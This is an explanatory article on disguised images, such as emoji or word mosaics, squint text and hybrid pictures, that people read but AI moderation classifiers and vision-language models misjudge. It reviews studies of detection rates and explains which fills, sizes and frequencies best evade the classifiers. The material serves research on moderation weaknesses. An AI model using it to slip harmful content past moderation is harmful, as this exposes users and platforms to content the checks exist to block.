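# Disguised images: pictures that people can read and AI classifiers misjudge

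## What a disguised image is, and how a classifier reads one

A disguised image is a picture whose content most people can recognise but which a classifier assigns to a wrong class, usually a harmless one. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as "allowed" and "not allowed". For example, a picture might show the word NO in large letters made of small smiling emojis. A person who glances at it reports the word NO and may mention the emojis. An AI model that has to describe the picture's tone may also report the word, or it may report only a cheerful pattern of smiling faces.

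Which of the two happens depends on the model and on what fills the letters. Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Text Speaks Louder than Vision*, drew 100 negative words in uncoloured smileys. GPT-4o judged the tone correctly for 88 per cent of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 32 per cent. In a similar test by Hua and West (2026), in *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art*, Gemini 3 Flash scored 40 per cent at full image size and Kimi K2.5 scored 60. With cheerful words in place of the smileys, which are a rather weak disguise, all four models scored zero.

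### Two conditions and three hard cases

Write x for the image, c for the class in which its content belongs, and f(x) for the class that the classifier returns. The image counts as disguised, for that classifier, if two things hold at once:

1. Most people who look at x recognise the content that puts it in c.
2. f(x) is not c.

*Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) states the same two conditions for content moderation, the screening of uploads for prohibited material: human users can still read the harmful content, and the model returns "safe". Neither condition requires a particular technique, so the fused English words in *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) qualify as well as the smileys do. People read these words easily, but GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini recognised them at most a fifth of the time.

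Whether a picture counts as disguised depends on the classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can misjudge a picture that GPT-4o classifies correctly, and a model update can end a disguise even if the picture stays the same. It also depends on the people viewing the picture, which causes most of the difficulty with the definition.

Some pictures hide their content from people too. For *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated 1,860 scenes with messages worked into them and had three annotators examine each one, first as it was and then blurred or shrunk. The annotators found no complete message in 289 scenes. These fail the first condition, and the researchers dropped them. In another 540, the annotators found the message only in the second round. It seems right to count these as disguised, since stepping back from a screen is ordinary, but the count then depends on generous viewing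 conditions. The annotators also belonged to the research team and worked from a known list of messages, so a casual viewer would probably notice less. In *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report results for HC-Bench, a set of 56 pictures with hidden text. Two readers who were free to squint recovered the text in only 35.7 per cent of the pictures on average, so when a model fails on one of them, people often could not read it either.

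Ordinary mistakes are harder to exclude. If a classifier labels an unaltered photo of a cat as a dog, the photo meets both conditions, but nothing about it disguises the cat. In a disguised image, the way the picture presents its content has to cause the error. Showing the classifier the same content plainly tests for this. Qu and colleagues ran that control with hateful words and symbols. GPT-4o flagged every plain image but only 2 to 3 per cent of the scenes that concealed a word or symbol, so the concealment accounts for the difference. OpenAI's Omni moderation classifier flagged about 4 per cent of the plain words, 3 per cent of the plain symbols, and about 1 per cent of the concealed words and symbols. Because it missed nearly all the plain images too, its failure on the concealed ones is very weak evidence about disguise.

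Some pictures carry messages that only their intended audience understands. TechRadar's *New report says criminals are using emojis to avoid detection* lists examples collected by the security company Flashpoint, such as a payment card emoji for "credit card" and a key for access to somebody's account. People and competent classifiers both recognise the key, but most people do not recognise the message, so the picture fails the first condition and is a code. "Most people" is best read as most viewers who know the script and the language. A moderator who wants to know whether a message gets through has some reason to consider only the intended audience, but then a private agreement between two friends could turn any holiday photo into a disguised image, and no experiment with ordinary participants could show otherwise.

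### From upload to verdict

An uploaded picture arrives as a compressed file. Software first decodes it into a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, and then usually resizes the grid. Some models need one fixed input size, while others accept a range. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models dropped the fixed size with Qwen2-VL, and the amount of data passed on now varies with the size of the picture.

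Resizing can make the picture a classifier processes quite different from the one a person uploaded. Shrinking the smiley picture far enough blurs the faces into grey while the letters N and O remain. Preprocessing software can also enlarge pictures, as it did when Peng and colleagues gave models copies of only 40 by 40 pixels. The software enforced a minimum area of 65,536 pixels, so it enlarged the copies to roughly 256 by 256.

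Next comes the vision encoder, the part that turns the image into numbers the rest of the model can use. Many current encoders follow the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into patches, small squares that it processes as single units. For an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patches P pixels on a side, the number of patches is

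N = HW / P²

A 224 by 224 pixel image divided into patches of 14 by 14 pixels has 16 patches across and 16 down, or 256 in all. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. A smiley 14 pixels wide fits into about one patch, so a letter O ten smileys tall runs through dozens of patches.

The encoder multiplies the numbers in each patch by trained weights to get one vector per patch, a list of 1,024 numbers in the "Large" version of the design. It then adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. Before training, these position vectors carry no information about which patches lie above, below or beside each other, so the encoder has to learn this layout from examples. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 24 in the Large version, where each patch's vector takes in information from all the others. No single patch contains the whole O of the example, so any representation of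 that letter in the encoder would have to come from this exchange of information between patches.

The layers process one additional vector along with the patches, and its final state summarizes the whole image. A small network at the end, the classification head, converts this summary into a score for each class. The system then compares the score for "not allowed" with a threshold set by the operator. A picture that scores 0.30 passes if the threshold is 0.50. A threshold of 0.25 would stop it, along with every harmless picture that scores above 0.25.

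### Three kinds of reader

A dedicated moderation classifier works in much the same way. It takes an image, without a question, and returns scores or labels for fixed categories. One of Microsoft's services, for instance, grades an image from "very unlikely" to "very likely" in each of four categories, including hate and violence. Qu and colleagues counted a grade of "possible" or higher as a flag, which amounts to choosing a threshold.

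A text reader, or OCR (optical character recognition) program, detects marks shaped like characters and returns them as a string, which a separate text filter can then check. This works poorly on character mosaics because the filter checks only the string. If the large letters are made of small cheerful words, even a perfect transcription of those words contains nothing for the filter to flag. If the letters are made of smileys, the string may be empty.

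The third kind is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and a text, such as "Does this image contain anything offensive?", and answers in text. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design, which consists of a vision encoder, a merger and a large language model. The merger compresses each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one "visual token". Software splits the question into word fragments, also called tokens, and the language model produces its answer from both sets of tokens. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes the encoder of one VLM, LLaVA-1.5, as a visual tokenizer.

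The area of the picture that each token covers varies a good deal between models. For an image of 896 by 896 pixels, *VTCBench* (2025) gives 1,024 visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL. Google's Gemma 3 cuts the same image into 4,096 patches and then averages them down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). One token therefore covers a square 28 pixels wide in Qwen2.5-VL, 32 in Qwen3-VL and 56 in Gemma 3. Other models first cut a large picture into tiles, often 448 pixels on a side. Patches exchange information only with other patches in the same tile, as *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) explains. The parts of a large letter that straddles two tiles can therefore be combined only later, in the language model.

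A VLM asked to judge an image usually has no visible threshold. It answers "yes" or "no", and the answer can shift with the wording of the question, so Qu and colleagues asked each model three versions and averaged the results. Li and colleagues divide the process into perception, in which the model extracts what the image contains, and reasoning, in which it decides whether that content is acceptable. A failure at either stage produces the same verdict of "safe", so the verdict alone doesn't show which stage failed.

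### Emojis as text and emojis as pixels

Somebody can type the smiling NO into a chat as lines of emojis and spaces, or save it as an image file. The two look alike on a screen.

In the typed version, each emoji is a character with its own code number, like the letter A. Software converts the codes into tokens, and a language model receives those tokens in a row, without any picture. The shape of the N appears only when a screen lays the lines out one below the other. Language models can often interpret single emojis, however. For *When Smiley Turns Hostile* (2025), researchers replaced the sensitive words in 100 harmful requests with related emojis and asked models whether harmful intent came through. GPT-4o recognised it in 87 per cent of cases, Gemini Flash in 81, Qwen2.5-7B in 65 and Llama 3 8B in 41. Such systems are weaker at judging appearance. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026)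 describes the same weakness in text moderation tools generally, which work mainly on tokens and often overlook visual cues that any human reader uses.

An image file contains no emoji codes. A smiley is roughly one patch of coloured pixels, and a vision encoder has to recognise both the face and the letter that several dozen faces form. Unlike with typed emojis, the large shape is present in the input, so a failure to report it needs a different explanation. Disguised images are image files, not typed emojis, and results from one form do not carry over to the other.

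### Detection rate, attack success rate and false positives

The detection rate is the share of disguised images that a classifier catches, though studies define a catch differently. Qu and colleagues counted images flagged as hateful and called the result accuracy. Hua and West asked models for the emotional tone of a picture and counted every answer of "negative" as a catch. They argued that when the fill was harmless, only the large hostile word could prompt that answer.

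The attack success rate is the share of disguised images that the classifier passes as harmless. Because the classifier has only two possible verdicts, the attack success rate and the detection rate add up to 100 per cent. GPT-5 passed 98.6 per cent of the 1,700 images that Li and colleagues published in 2026, so its detection rate was 1.4 per cent.

Neither figure means much without the false positive rate, the share of harmless images that a detector wrongly flags, because a program that flags everything would detect every disguised image. Li and colleagues therefore also collected 1,700 harmless pictures, and Qwen3-VL-235B flagged 1.5 per cent of them, about 26. At that rate, a platform with a million harmless uploads a day would wrongly block 15,000 of them. The emoji tests described at the start had no such control. Every picture spelled something negative, so a model that always answered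 "negative" would have had a perfect score. This matters little for the scores of zero, but GPT-4o's 88 per cent may partly reflect a bias towards answering "negative", although the one reply to an emoji picture that Wang and colleagues print does name the hidden word.

Li and colleagues add a text extraction rate, the share of images for which the model's answer contains every character of the hidden text. It is meant to separate images the model could not read from images it read and misjudged. Taken literally, the test is lenient for short English words, because an answer about a "brown stone" contains both letters of NO.

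### Exact match and ANLS

The strictest measure for copying out text is exact match, which counts an answer only if it is identical to the true text, apart from capitals and stray spaces. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) used it in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* to test pictures with two texts in the same place, for instance SORRY ROBOT in thin outlines over HAPPY HUMAN in soft shading. At 512 by 512 pixels, people matched the shaded text exactly in 96.3 per cent of the pictures. None of six models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, matched it in more than 1 per cent.

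Exact match gives an answer with one wrong letter the same score as a blank one. A softer measure is based on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Turning SORRY ROBOT into HAPPY HUMAN takes nine substitutions in eleven characters, so the similarity is 1 − 9/11, or 0.18, even though the answer is entirely wrong. In the same experiment, Gemini 3.6 Flash with detailed instructions averaged 0.32 on the shaded text but matched only 0.7 per cent of it exactly, and the six models' second phrases mostly had nothing to do with the real one.

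ANLS (average normalised Levenshtein similarity) deals with this by a cut-off. Let d be the distance between the answer and the true text, and L the length of the longer string, the divisor that *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) specifies. The score for one answer is

s = 1 − d/L if d/L is below 0.5, and otherwise s = 0.

*Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019), which proposed the measure, explains that an answer that is half wrong is probably a different text, whereas a few wrong letters are reading errors. For the true text HAPPY HUMAN, the answer HAPPY HUMAM scores 1 − 1/11, or 0.91, and SORRY ROBOT scores 0. The average over all answers, multiplied by 100, gives a figure between 0 and 100.

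Peng and colleagues applied it in October 2026 to 1,076 images from a working moderation system, in which broad areas of light and dark form the text. People scored 98.6, Claude Opus 5 22.26, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.15 and GPT-6 Astra 8.33. Any answer that earns credit earns more than half a point, so a score of 22 means the model got between 22 and 45 per cent of the texts more than half right.

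## Pictures built from emojis, letters and words

A character mosaic is a picture or word whose dark areas consist of small characters or emojis, such as the word NO drawn in smileys. A program lays the shape on a grid, puts a character into each dark cell and leaves the light cells empty. The small characters are called the fill. Almost any character can fill almost any shape, so the fill may mean something quite different from the picture or word it forms.

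Psychologists know such figures from David Navon's *Forest before trees* (1977), in which he showed people large letters made of small ones, such as an H made of S's. People named the large letter about equally fast whether or not the small ones matched it, but a mismatched large letter slowed them down when they had to name the small ones. Researchers who study VLMs still cite the paper, for instance in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026). A mosaic works as a disguise when a classifier shows the opposite pattern and returns the small characters but not the large word.

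### An H in 17 smileys

A grid five cells wide and seven cells high has room for a capital H:

```
# . . . #
# . . . #
# . . . #
# # # # #
# . . . #
# . . . #
# . . . #
```

The H's uprights fill seven cells each and its crossbar fills three more, so 17 cells are filled and 18 are empty. If each filled cell holds the same 14-pixel-wide smiley, the picture measures 70 by 98 pixels, and a vision encoder with 14-pixel patches cuts it into 35 patches. If the emojis line up with the patches, each patch holds either one whole smiley or nothing. The encoder therefore starts with 17 copies of one vector and 18 of another, and only the position vectors it adds distinguish this H from any other arrangement of the same patches.

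Moving the left cell of the H's crossbar up by one and the right cell down by one turns the H into an N. The picture still has 17 smileys, and no patch contains anything new. There are about 4.5 billion ways to place 17 smileys in 35 cells, and all of them produce the same list of patch contents if positions are left out. A classifier that used only this list could recognise every smiley and still have no basis for naming the letter.

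Shrinking the picture sevenfold makes each emoji 2 pixels wide, too small to show eyes or a mouth. The H is still 10 by 14 pixels, which is large enough to read, and it fits inside a single patch, so the encoder no longer has to combine 35 patches to recognise it. Software that enlarges small images would spread the H over several patches again, but its strokes would be plain grey, without faces.

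In real mosaics, emojis seldom line up with the patches, so one patch may hold the right half of one face and the left half of the next. Many mosaics also mix different emojis or words.

### The same words in seven fills

Whether models recognize the large letter depends heavily on what fills it. In April 2025, Wang and colleagues drew their 100 negative words with seven fills: smileys, solid blocks, symbols such as $ and #, digits, capital letters, positive words such as GOOD, and fragments of hopeful poetry. Five VLMs had to classify the tone of each picture as positive, negative or neutral. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each model called negative, which was always the correct answer.

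| Fill | GPT-4o | Gemini Flash 1.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen 72B | LLaMA 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid blocks | 100 | 84 | 40 | 84 | 30 |
| Symbols | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital letters | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emojis | 88 | 88 | 32 | 92 | 23 |
| Poem fragments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong answers depended on the fill. Models mostly classified pictures filled with digits or letters as neutral. GPT-4o classified as positive 80 per cent of the pictures filled with positive words and 84 per cent of those filled with poetry. Its explanations mentioned love, warmth and hope but not the insult that the words were arranged to spell. Wang and colleagues call this a text-priority bias, a tendency to judge a picture by the meaning of its characters and overlook the shape they form.

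There is fairly good evidence that the fill itself interferes with recognition, at least in GPT-4o, and that the problem isn't letters and verse forming worse shapes than symbols do. The researchers compared the mosaics with the plain words they came from, using a standard measure of structural similarity between images, and symbols, digits, capital letters and poems all scored nearly the same. But GPT-4o's own similarity ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 6.96 for symbols to 1.97 for poems. With the plain word next to the mosaic, GPT-4o recognised the large word in 55 per cent of the letter-filled pictures, up from 4 per cent, but still in none of those filled with poetry.

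Telling GPT-4o not to use text recognition did not change its scores at all. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias lies in the model's architecture. But this instruction is a poor test of that, because a VLM has no separate text reader that a prompt could switch off.

The researchers also rank their fills by "semantic complexity", from meaningless blocks to poetry, and argue that richer meaning interferes more. This fits GPT-4o's results well, but not those of the other four models, which failed on every picture made of symbols, even though a dollar sign next to a hash means nothing in particular. Any kind of typed text seems to have been enough to mislead those four.

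Emojis do not fit the scale either. Wang and colleagues rated them as highly complex, and a smiling face has an obvious positive meaning, yet the models scored far higher on emojis than on letters or words. The discussion section describes this accuracy as high for all models and mentions GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen, but the paper's table gives only 32 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 23 for LLaMA.

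However, Claude and LLaMA also did badly on words made of solid blocks, which are hardly disguised. Each model scored between 12 points lower and 8 points higher on emojis than on blocks. The emoji exception is therefore best stated relative to blocks: filling a word with smileys lowers a model's score little more than filling it with solid blocks does.

### Eight models and ten sizes

Hua and West repeated the test in June 2026 with newer models. They added positive Chinese words as an eighth fill, used harmful words in both English and Chinese, and rendered every mosaic at ten sizes, from a tenth of the full width and height to full size. The eight models were Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, Mistral Small 3.2, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-VL 30B and Nemotron Nano 12B.

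Each condition used only 20 words per language, so a single word changes a score by five percentage points. On full-size English emoji mosaics, Gemini scored 40 per cent (8 of 20 words), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 22 to 61 per cent, and Kimi scored 60 per cent, with an interval of about 39 to 78 per cent. The intervals overlap so much that the experiment cannot show which model is better at reading these mosaics.

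The pooled figures are steadier because eight models, ten sizes and 40 words give up to 3,200 answers for each fill, though these are worth less than 3,200 independent tests because the same 40 words recur throughout. The pooled detection rate was 0.453 for blocks, 0.412 for emojis, 0.206 for Chinese words, 0.190 for poem fragments and 0.062 for English words. Detection rates varied widely between models. On blocks, Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 0.788 and Kimi K2.5 0.732 across all sizes, while Mistral Small never detected a word filled with capital letters or English words at any size.

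Larger pictures were usually harder for the models. Detection fell significantly with size in 37 of the 62 combinations of model and fill for which Hua and West could compute a trend, and it rose significantly in none. At least six of the eight models showed the decline for digits, letters, poems and both kinds of words, but only Mistral Small showed it for blocks. This is what one would expect if legible characters cause the difficulty, because shrinking a picture makes its words unreadable, while a solid block has nothing to read at any size. With English words as fill, detection was already close to zero at 40 per cent of full size.

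To locate the drop, Hua and West fitted a curve for each model and fill. If p is the probability of detection and r is the size as a fraction of full size, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βr

and p passes one half at r = −α/β. When β is negative, the model detects more than half of the words below that size and fewer than half above it. Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL had positive thresholds for all eight fills. Llama 4 Maverick's threshold for blocks was −0.48. No picture has a negative size, so this means that the fitted curve lies below one half even at the smallest size in the test. Grok 4.1 Fast's detection barely changed with size, which leaves β near zero and the threshold almost undefined. Its confidence interval for poem fragments runs from −56 to 43.

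With Chinese words, the Chinese models did better than the Western ones at small sizes and worse at large sizes. At a tenth of full size, the two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL, together detected 69 per cent of the words and the six Western models 36 per cent. At 80 per cent of full size and above, the Chinese models detected none and the Western models between 11 and 13 per cent. English fill produced no comparable reversal. Hua and West hypothesise that models with better Chinese pay more attention to the Chinese characters as soon as these become legible. If so, the models fail because they are good at reading the fill, as a text-priority bias would predict. The test included only two Chinese models, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

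The researchers are more confident that the language of the hidden word makes little difference, since only 30 of 640 comparisons between English and Chinese were significant. That count is weak evidence, because with only 20 words in each language, even a difference between 40 and 70 per cent would not reach significance.

*ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports a related trade-off, using 3,526 drawings that artists had made from keyboard characters. The characters mostly form strokes, such as a bracket for the curve of an ear, rather than fill areas. Models had to pick the right subject from several options, a task on which guessing would score about 25 per cent and three people averaged 98 per cent. Open models with better scores on text-reading benchmarks tended to do worse. An early Qwen-VL model scored 52 per cent, and its 2025 successor of the same size scored 35 per cent.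 But many things change between two generations of a model, and GPT-5 reached 88 per cent in the version of September 2025, so a model evidently does not have to give up one skill for the other.

### Why smileys make a weak disguise

If a platform published every image that a model did not label "negative", GPT-4o would have let through 12 of the 100 emoji mosaics in the 2025 experiment and all 100 of those filled with positive words. In Hua and West's pooled results, 59 per cent of the emoji mosaics and 94 per cent of the word mosaics would get through. The models miss a hostile word much more often when it is built from small readable words than when it is built from smiling emojis. A filter that misses 59 per cent of emoji mosaics is still inadequate, but much of that failure has little to do with emojis, since the same models missed 55 per cent of the words drawn in solid blocks.

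Wang and colleagues suggest that models treat emojis as part of the picture and not as text, so the large word would be the only text competing for the model's attention. Their evidence is that responses to emoji mosaics took 35 per cent longer, which they interpret as a sign of a different processing pathway. This evidence is weak because a vision encoder does the same amount of calculation for every image of a given size, so treating emojis differently inside the encoder would take no extra time. Longer answers or busier servers would produce the same delay.

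An experiment without emojis provides better support. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) drew two versions of 15 grids, each 15 by 15 cells. One version marked filled cells with hashes and empty cells with dots, and the other showed filled cells as plain black squares. Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking had to copy out the grids. Levental scored them by F1, which combines the share of cells reported as filled that were correct with the share of filled cells that the model reported. They scored 83, 84 and 63 per cent respectively with hashes, and 30, 39 and 29 per cent with squares.

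Both versions were image files processed by the same encoders, so these models handle recognisable characters differently from other marks. The difference is one of degree. In a smaller test with three grids, square-shaped Unicode characters, which look like pictures but have their own character codes, scored between 69 and 77 per cent. Emojis could plausibly fall somewhere on such a range too.

Characters helped in Levental's test but do so much damage in mosaics because the tasks differ. To copy a grid, a model has to identify each character and its place, but to read a mosaic it has to disregard what the characters are. A model could copy all 17 hashes of the H above, row by row, without identifying the letter they form.

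Words made of ordinary objects provide a more direct comparison, because a model cannot read a seashell as text. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, December 2025) tested twelve models on a filtered selection of pictures in which objects such as shells, fruit or flowers formed a word. GPT-4o read 90.6 per cent of these words, Grok 4 read 88.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro read 84.4 per cent. Four people who knew that the pictures contained words read 97 per cent. When the same researchers blended words into whole scenes, GPT-4o read 0.3 per cent. A good model can thus read a large word fairly easily as long as its parts are separate objects that carry no text of their own. Smileys also meet this condition if the model does not treat them as text.

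A simpler explanation, which nobody has excluded, is that emojis may draw clearer letters. A row of round faces forms a fairly even band, as a row of blocks does, while letters and words leave irregular gaps. The similarity check by Wang and colleagues covered symbols, digits, letters and poems, but not emojis. Replacing each smiley with a blank disc of the same size and darkness would test this explanation. If the discs scored like the smileys, the even drawing would be enough to explain the result. GPT-4o's score is also for uncoloured faces, and may not hold for the yellow ones that people post.

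### Tone as a stand-in for moderation

Moderators do not judge whether a picture has a negative tone. The 2025 word list includes MURKY, MEAGER and HOARSE, which no platform prohibits. A model can also read a word correctly without classifying its tone as negative. In an example from Hua and West, Gemini 3 Flash was shown a mild swear word in solid blocks, with a digit in place of one letter. It copied the characters correctly but called the picture neutral, which the experiment counts as a failure to see the word.

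Hua and West regard such cases as marginal. But with only 20 words per condition, each one lowers the detection rate by five percentage points. These cases may help explain why Gemini detected only 60 per cent of the full-size English words in solid blocks. The absolute detection rates are therefore doubtful estimates of what a moderation system would catch.

The ranking of the fills is much more reliable, because every fill spelled the same words, so a word that a model considers neutral lowers the score for blocks as well as for emojis. The pooled score for emojis was 91 per cent of the score for blocks, and the score for English words was 14 per cent of it. A model that read both an insult and the cheerful words forming it might reasonably call the overall tone positive, and would then be wrongly scored as missing the insult. That cannot be the main reason for the low scores, because GPT-4o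 detected only 4 per cent of the words formed from random capital letters, which have no cheerful meaning to outweigh an insult.

Li, Zhou and colleagues scored reading and judgement separately. Each of their posts combined a sentence that lacked a word with a picture that supplied it, and only the two together were harmful. When the word appeared in plain black type, GPT-4o read it in every post and judged 73.2 per cent of the posts harmful. When objects formed the word, it read 90.6 per cent and judged 68.5 per cent harmful, so the disguise added less than five points to an error rate that was already 27 per cent. The share that Qwen2.5-VL 72B judged harmful fell further, from 97.5 to 78.0 per cent, and it flagged about 5 per cent of the posts without having read the word. A model's verdict alone therefore does not show whether it read the disguised word.

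People make similar mistakes when they haven't been warned. Li, Zhou and colleagues showed posts to 114 participants without mentioning hidden words. When the words were made of objects, participants on phones judged the posts harmful 70 per cent of the time and those on desktop computers 68 per cent, about the same as GPT-4o. The comparison is rough at best because it rests on only two posts.

### What newer models can do

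The models that Hua and West tested appear to be the most recent with published scores on emoji mosaics, and developers have since replaced several of them. Later experiments test parts of the same skill.

Chong (2026), in *Perceptual Gaps*, studied large characters drawn with keyboard symbols as a possible CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to admit people and keep out software. The 500 samples used more than 50 decorative fonts and spelled random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits, so no model could guess a word from its first half. In April 2026, none of the models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got a single string completely right. Scoring whole strings is harsh, though, because a reader who gets each character right 55 per cent of the time would complete a string of seven characters about once in 66 attempts and a string of eleven about once in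 700.

Gemini 3 Flash averaged 55 per cent character similarity when it received the puzzles as images, and GPT-5.2 averaged 28. The models had to give the text itself, so the objection about tone does not apply, and the results confirm that models from early 2026 had serious trouble reading large letters made of typed characters. The test is weaker evidence about disguise, because Chong states that most people can solve the puzzles but reports no human scores, and some decorative fonts are hard for anyone to read.

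Recent models are much better at identifying what is in each cell of a grid. In *ROSE* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues showed models grids of nearly identical emojis, Chinese characters or small pictures with a few exceptions, and asked them to count the exceptions or give their coordinates. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 92.2 per cent of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.4 and seven other models between 14.3 and 50.3. One trained person solved 98.8 per cent. To recover an H made of smileys, a system mostly needs to locate the cells that differ, so GPT-5.5 probably has the necessary information. The models were never asked whether those cells formed a letter, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.5 would recognise the H.

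*HumanSightBench* (2026), by Su, Lin and colleagues, contains 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of eight models, with 65.6 per cent, when a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was right. The researchers had removed questions that models answered too easily, so this score does not measure how often GPT-6 Astra errs on ordinary pictures. None of the 21 groups of questions is about mosaics, but one printed example is similar. It shows a panda formed by zigzag stripes, which GPT-6 Astra called a "cat" twice and a "tiger" once. Qwen 3.8 Max, Seed Evolving and Kimi K2.6 also missed the panda in all their attempts. A single picture chosen because models failed on it cannot show how common the failure is, but some of the strongest models of November 2026 could still fail to recognise a whole shape made of smaller parts.

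## Messages hidden in the broad light and dark of a scene

Squint text is text formed by the broad light and dark areas of an image. Unlike a character mosaic, it has no separate parts that a viewer can count. In a painting of a snowy village, for example, the roofs, hedges and shadows may be arranged so that the darker areas form the word NO. A viewer close to the screen sees a village but can read the word from across the room. Squint text is easiest to read when the image is small, blurred or far away. Peng and colleagues, who named it, found it mostly in profile photos, where it spelled out web domains, contact details and slogans.

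### Low and high spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how finely brightness varies across an image. Its unit is the cycle, which is one light stretch and the dark stretch next to it. A picket fence with 40 white pickets and 40 dark gaps has 40 cycles per image, while a dark hill beside a bright sky has about one. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry edges and texture. Blurring or shrinking an image removes the high frequencies first.

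The H made of 17 smileys contains both broad and fine patterns. Its uprights stand four cells apart in a grid five cells wide, which makes 1.25 cycles across the picture. The five smileys in the crossbar make five cycles, and their eyes and mouths make many more. This is why shrinking the picture removed the faces but left the H.

A longer message on one line needs finer shading. In experiments on reading letters through visual noise, the noise interfered most at about three cycles per letter, which suggests that people rely mainly on that band. The word NO, stretched across a whole picture, would then need about 6 cycles per image. The eleven characters of HAPPY HUMAN would need about 33, which is closer to the frequencies of the scene's own details.

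### Two pictures in one frame

The simplest way to separate a broad picture from a fine one is the hybrid image, which Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, built from the blurred version of one picture and the fine detail of another. If A is the picture for distant viewers, B the picture for close viewers and G a blur, the hybrid is

H = G(A) + (B − G(B))

The term in brackets is what the blur removes from B, so it contains B's edges and texture but none of its broad light and dark. If A and B are the same picture, the two terms add up to the original.

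A row of eight pixels is enough to show the effect. Let A be dark on the left and light on the right, let B be a row of stripes, and let the blur replace each pair of pixels by its average:

```
A            60   60   60   60  140  140  140  140
B           120   80  120   80  120   80  120   80
G(B)        100  100  100  100  100  100  100  100
B - G(B)    +20  -20  +20  -20  +20  -20  +20  -20
H            80   40   80   40  160  120  160  120
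```

The blur leaves this A unchanged, so H is A plus the last line of differences. Up close, H is striped all the way across. Averaging its pairs removes the stripes and gives 60, 60, 60, 60, 140, 140, 140, 140, which is A.

Real blurs fade frequencies out gradually. Oliva and colleagues used Gaussian filters and defined the cut-off c as the frequency that the blur reduces to half its strength. At frequency f, such a blur keeps the fraction

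g(f) = 2^(−(f/c)²)

With a cut-off of 16 cycles per image, the hybrid contains 84 per cent of A's variation at 8 cycles and 16 per cent of B's. At 32 cycles it contains 6 per cent of A's and 94 per cent of B's. Around 16 cycles both pictures are present at half strength and interfere with each other. The researchers therefore gave each picture its own cut-off and left a gap between them. When they combined pictures of an angry man and a stern woman and let the bands overlap, the face looked ambiguous up close. With little overlap, it clearly looked like the woman up close and the man from a few metres away.

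The small parts of a mosaic are separate things, such as 17 smileys, arranged only by the large shape, whereas the fine detail of a hybrid is a complete picture. Someone viewing a hybrid therefore has no obvious reason to look for another picture.

### What distance does to a 20-centimetre picture

An eye responds to cycles per degree of its field of view, which depend on distance as well as on the picture. An image of width w at distance d spans an angle of

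θ = 2 arctan(w / 2d)

A picture 20 cm wide spans about 22.6 degrees when viewed from 50 cm. If its fine detail has 128 cycles across the width, that is 5.7 cycles per degree, which is easy to see. From 5 m, the picture spans only 2.3 degrees, and the same detail rises to 56 cycles per degree.

That is close to the limit of sight. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, moved a screen towards and away from 18 observers and measured the finest pattern they could detect. The average was 94 pixels per degree. A cycle needs at least two pixels, one light and one dark, so this equals 47 cycles per degree. Individual observers reached up to 60. An average observer would lose the 128-cycle detail at about 4.2 m, and one with exceptionally sharp sight might still detect it at 5 m. These limits apply to high-contrast patterns. Faint texture disappears at shorter distances,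 so a few steps back are often enough.

The word NO, at about 6 cycles per image, is only 2.6 cycles per degree at 5 m, so it remains visible after the details that covered it have disappeared. Shrinking the picture has the same effect as walking away from it. In a thumbnail 1.5 cm wide on a phone held at 35 cm, the 128 cycles appear at about 52 per degree.

People looking at a hybrid close up can miss the coarse picture altogether. In earlier experiments that Oliva and colleagues summarise, viewers who saw a hybrid for 30 milliseconds named the coarse picture, while those who saw it for 150 milliseconds named the fine one first. Neither group noticed that there were two pictures. Given more time and a reason to search, most people find the second picture by squinting or stepping back. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *SMSP* when their participants looked for characters hidden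 in scenes. A hidden message is therefore less reliably legible to people than a printed one, because some viewers will scroll past without noticing it.

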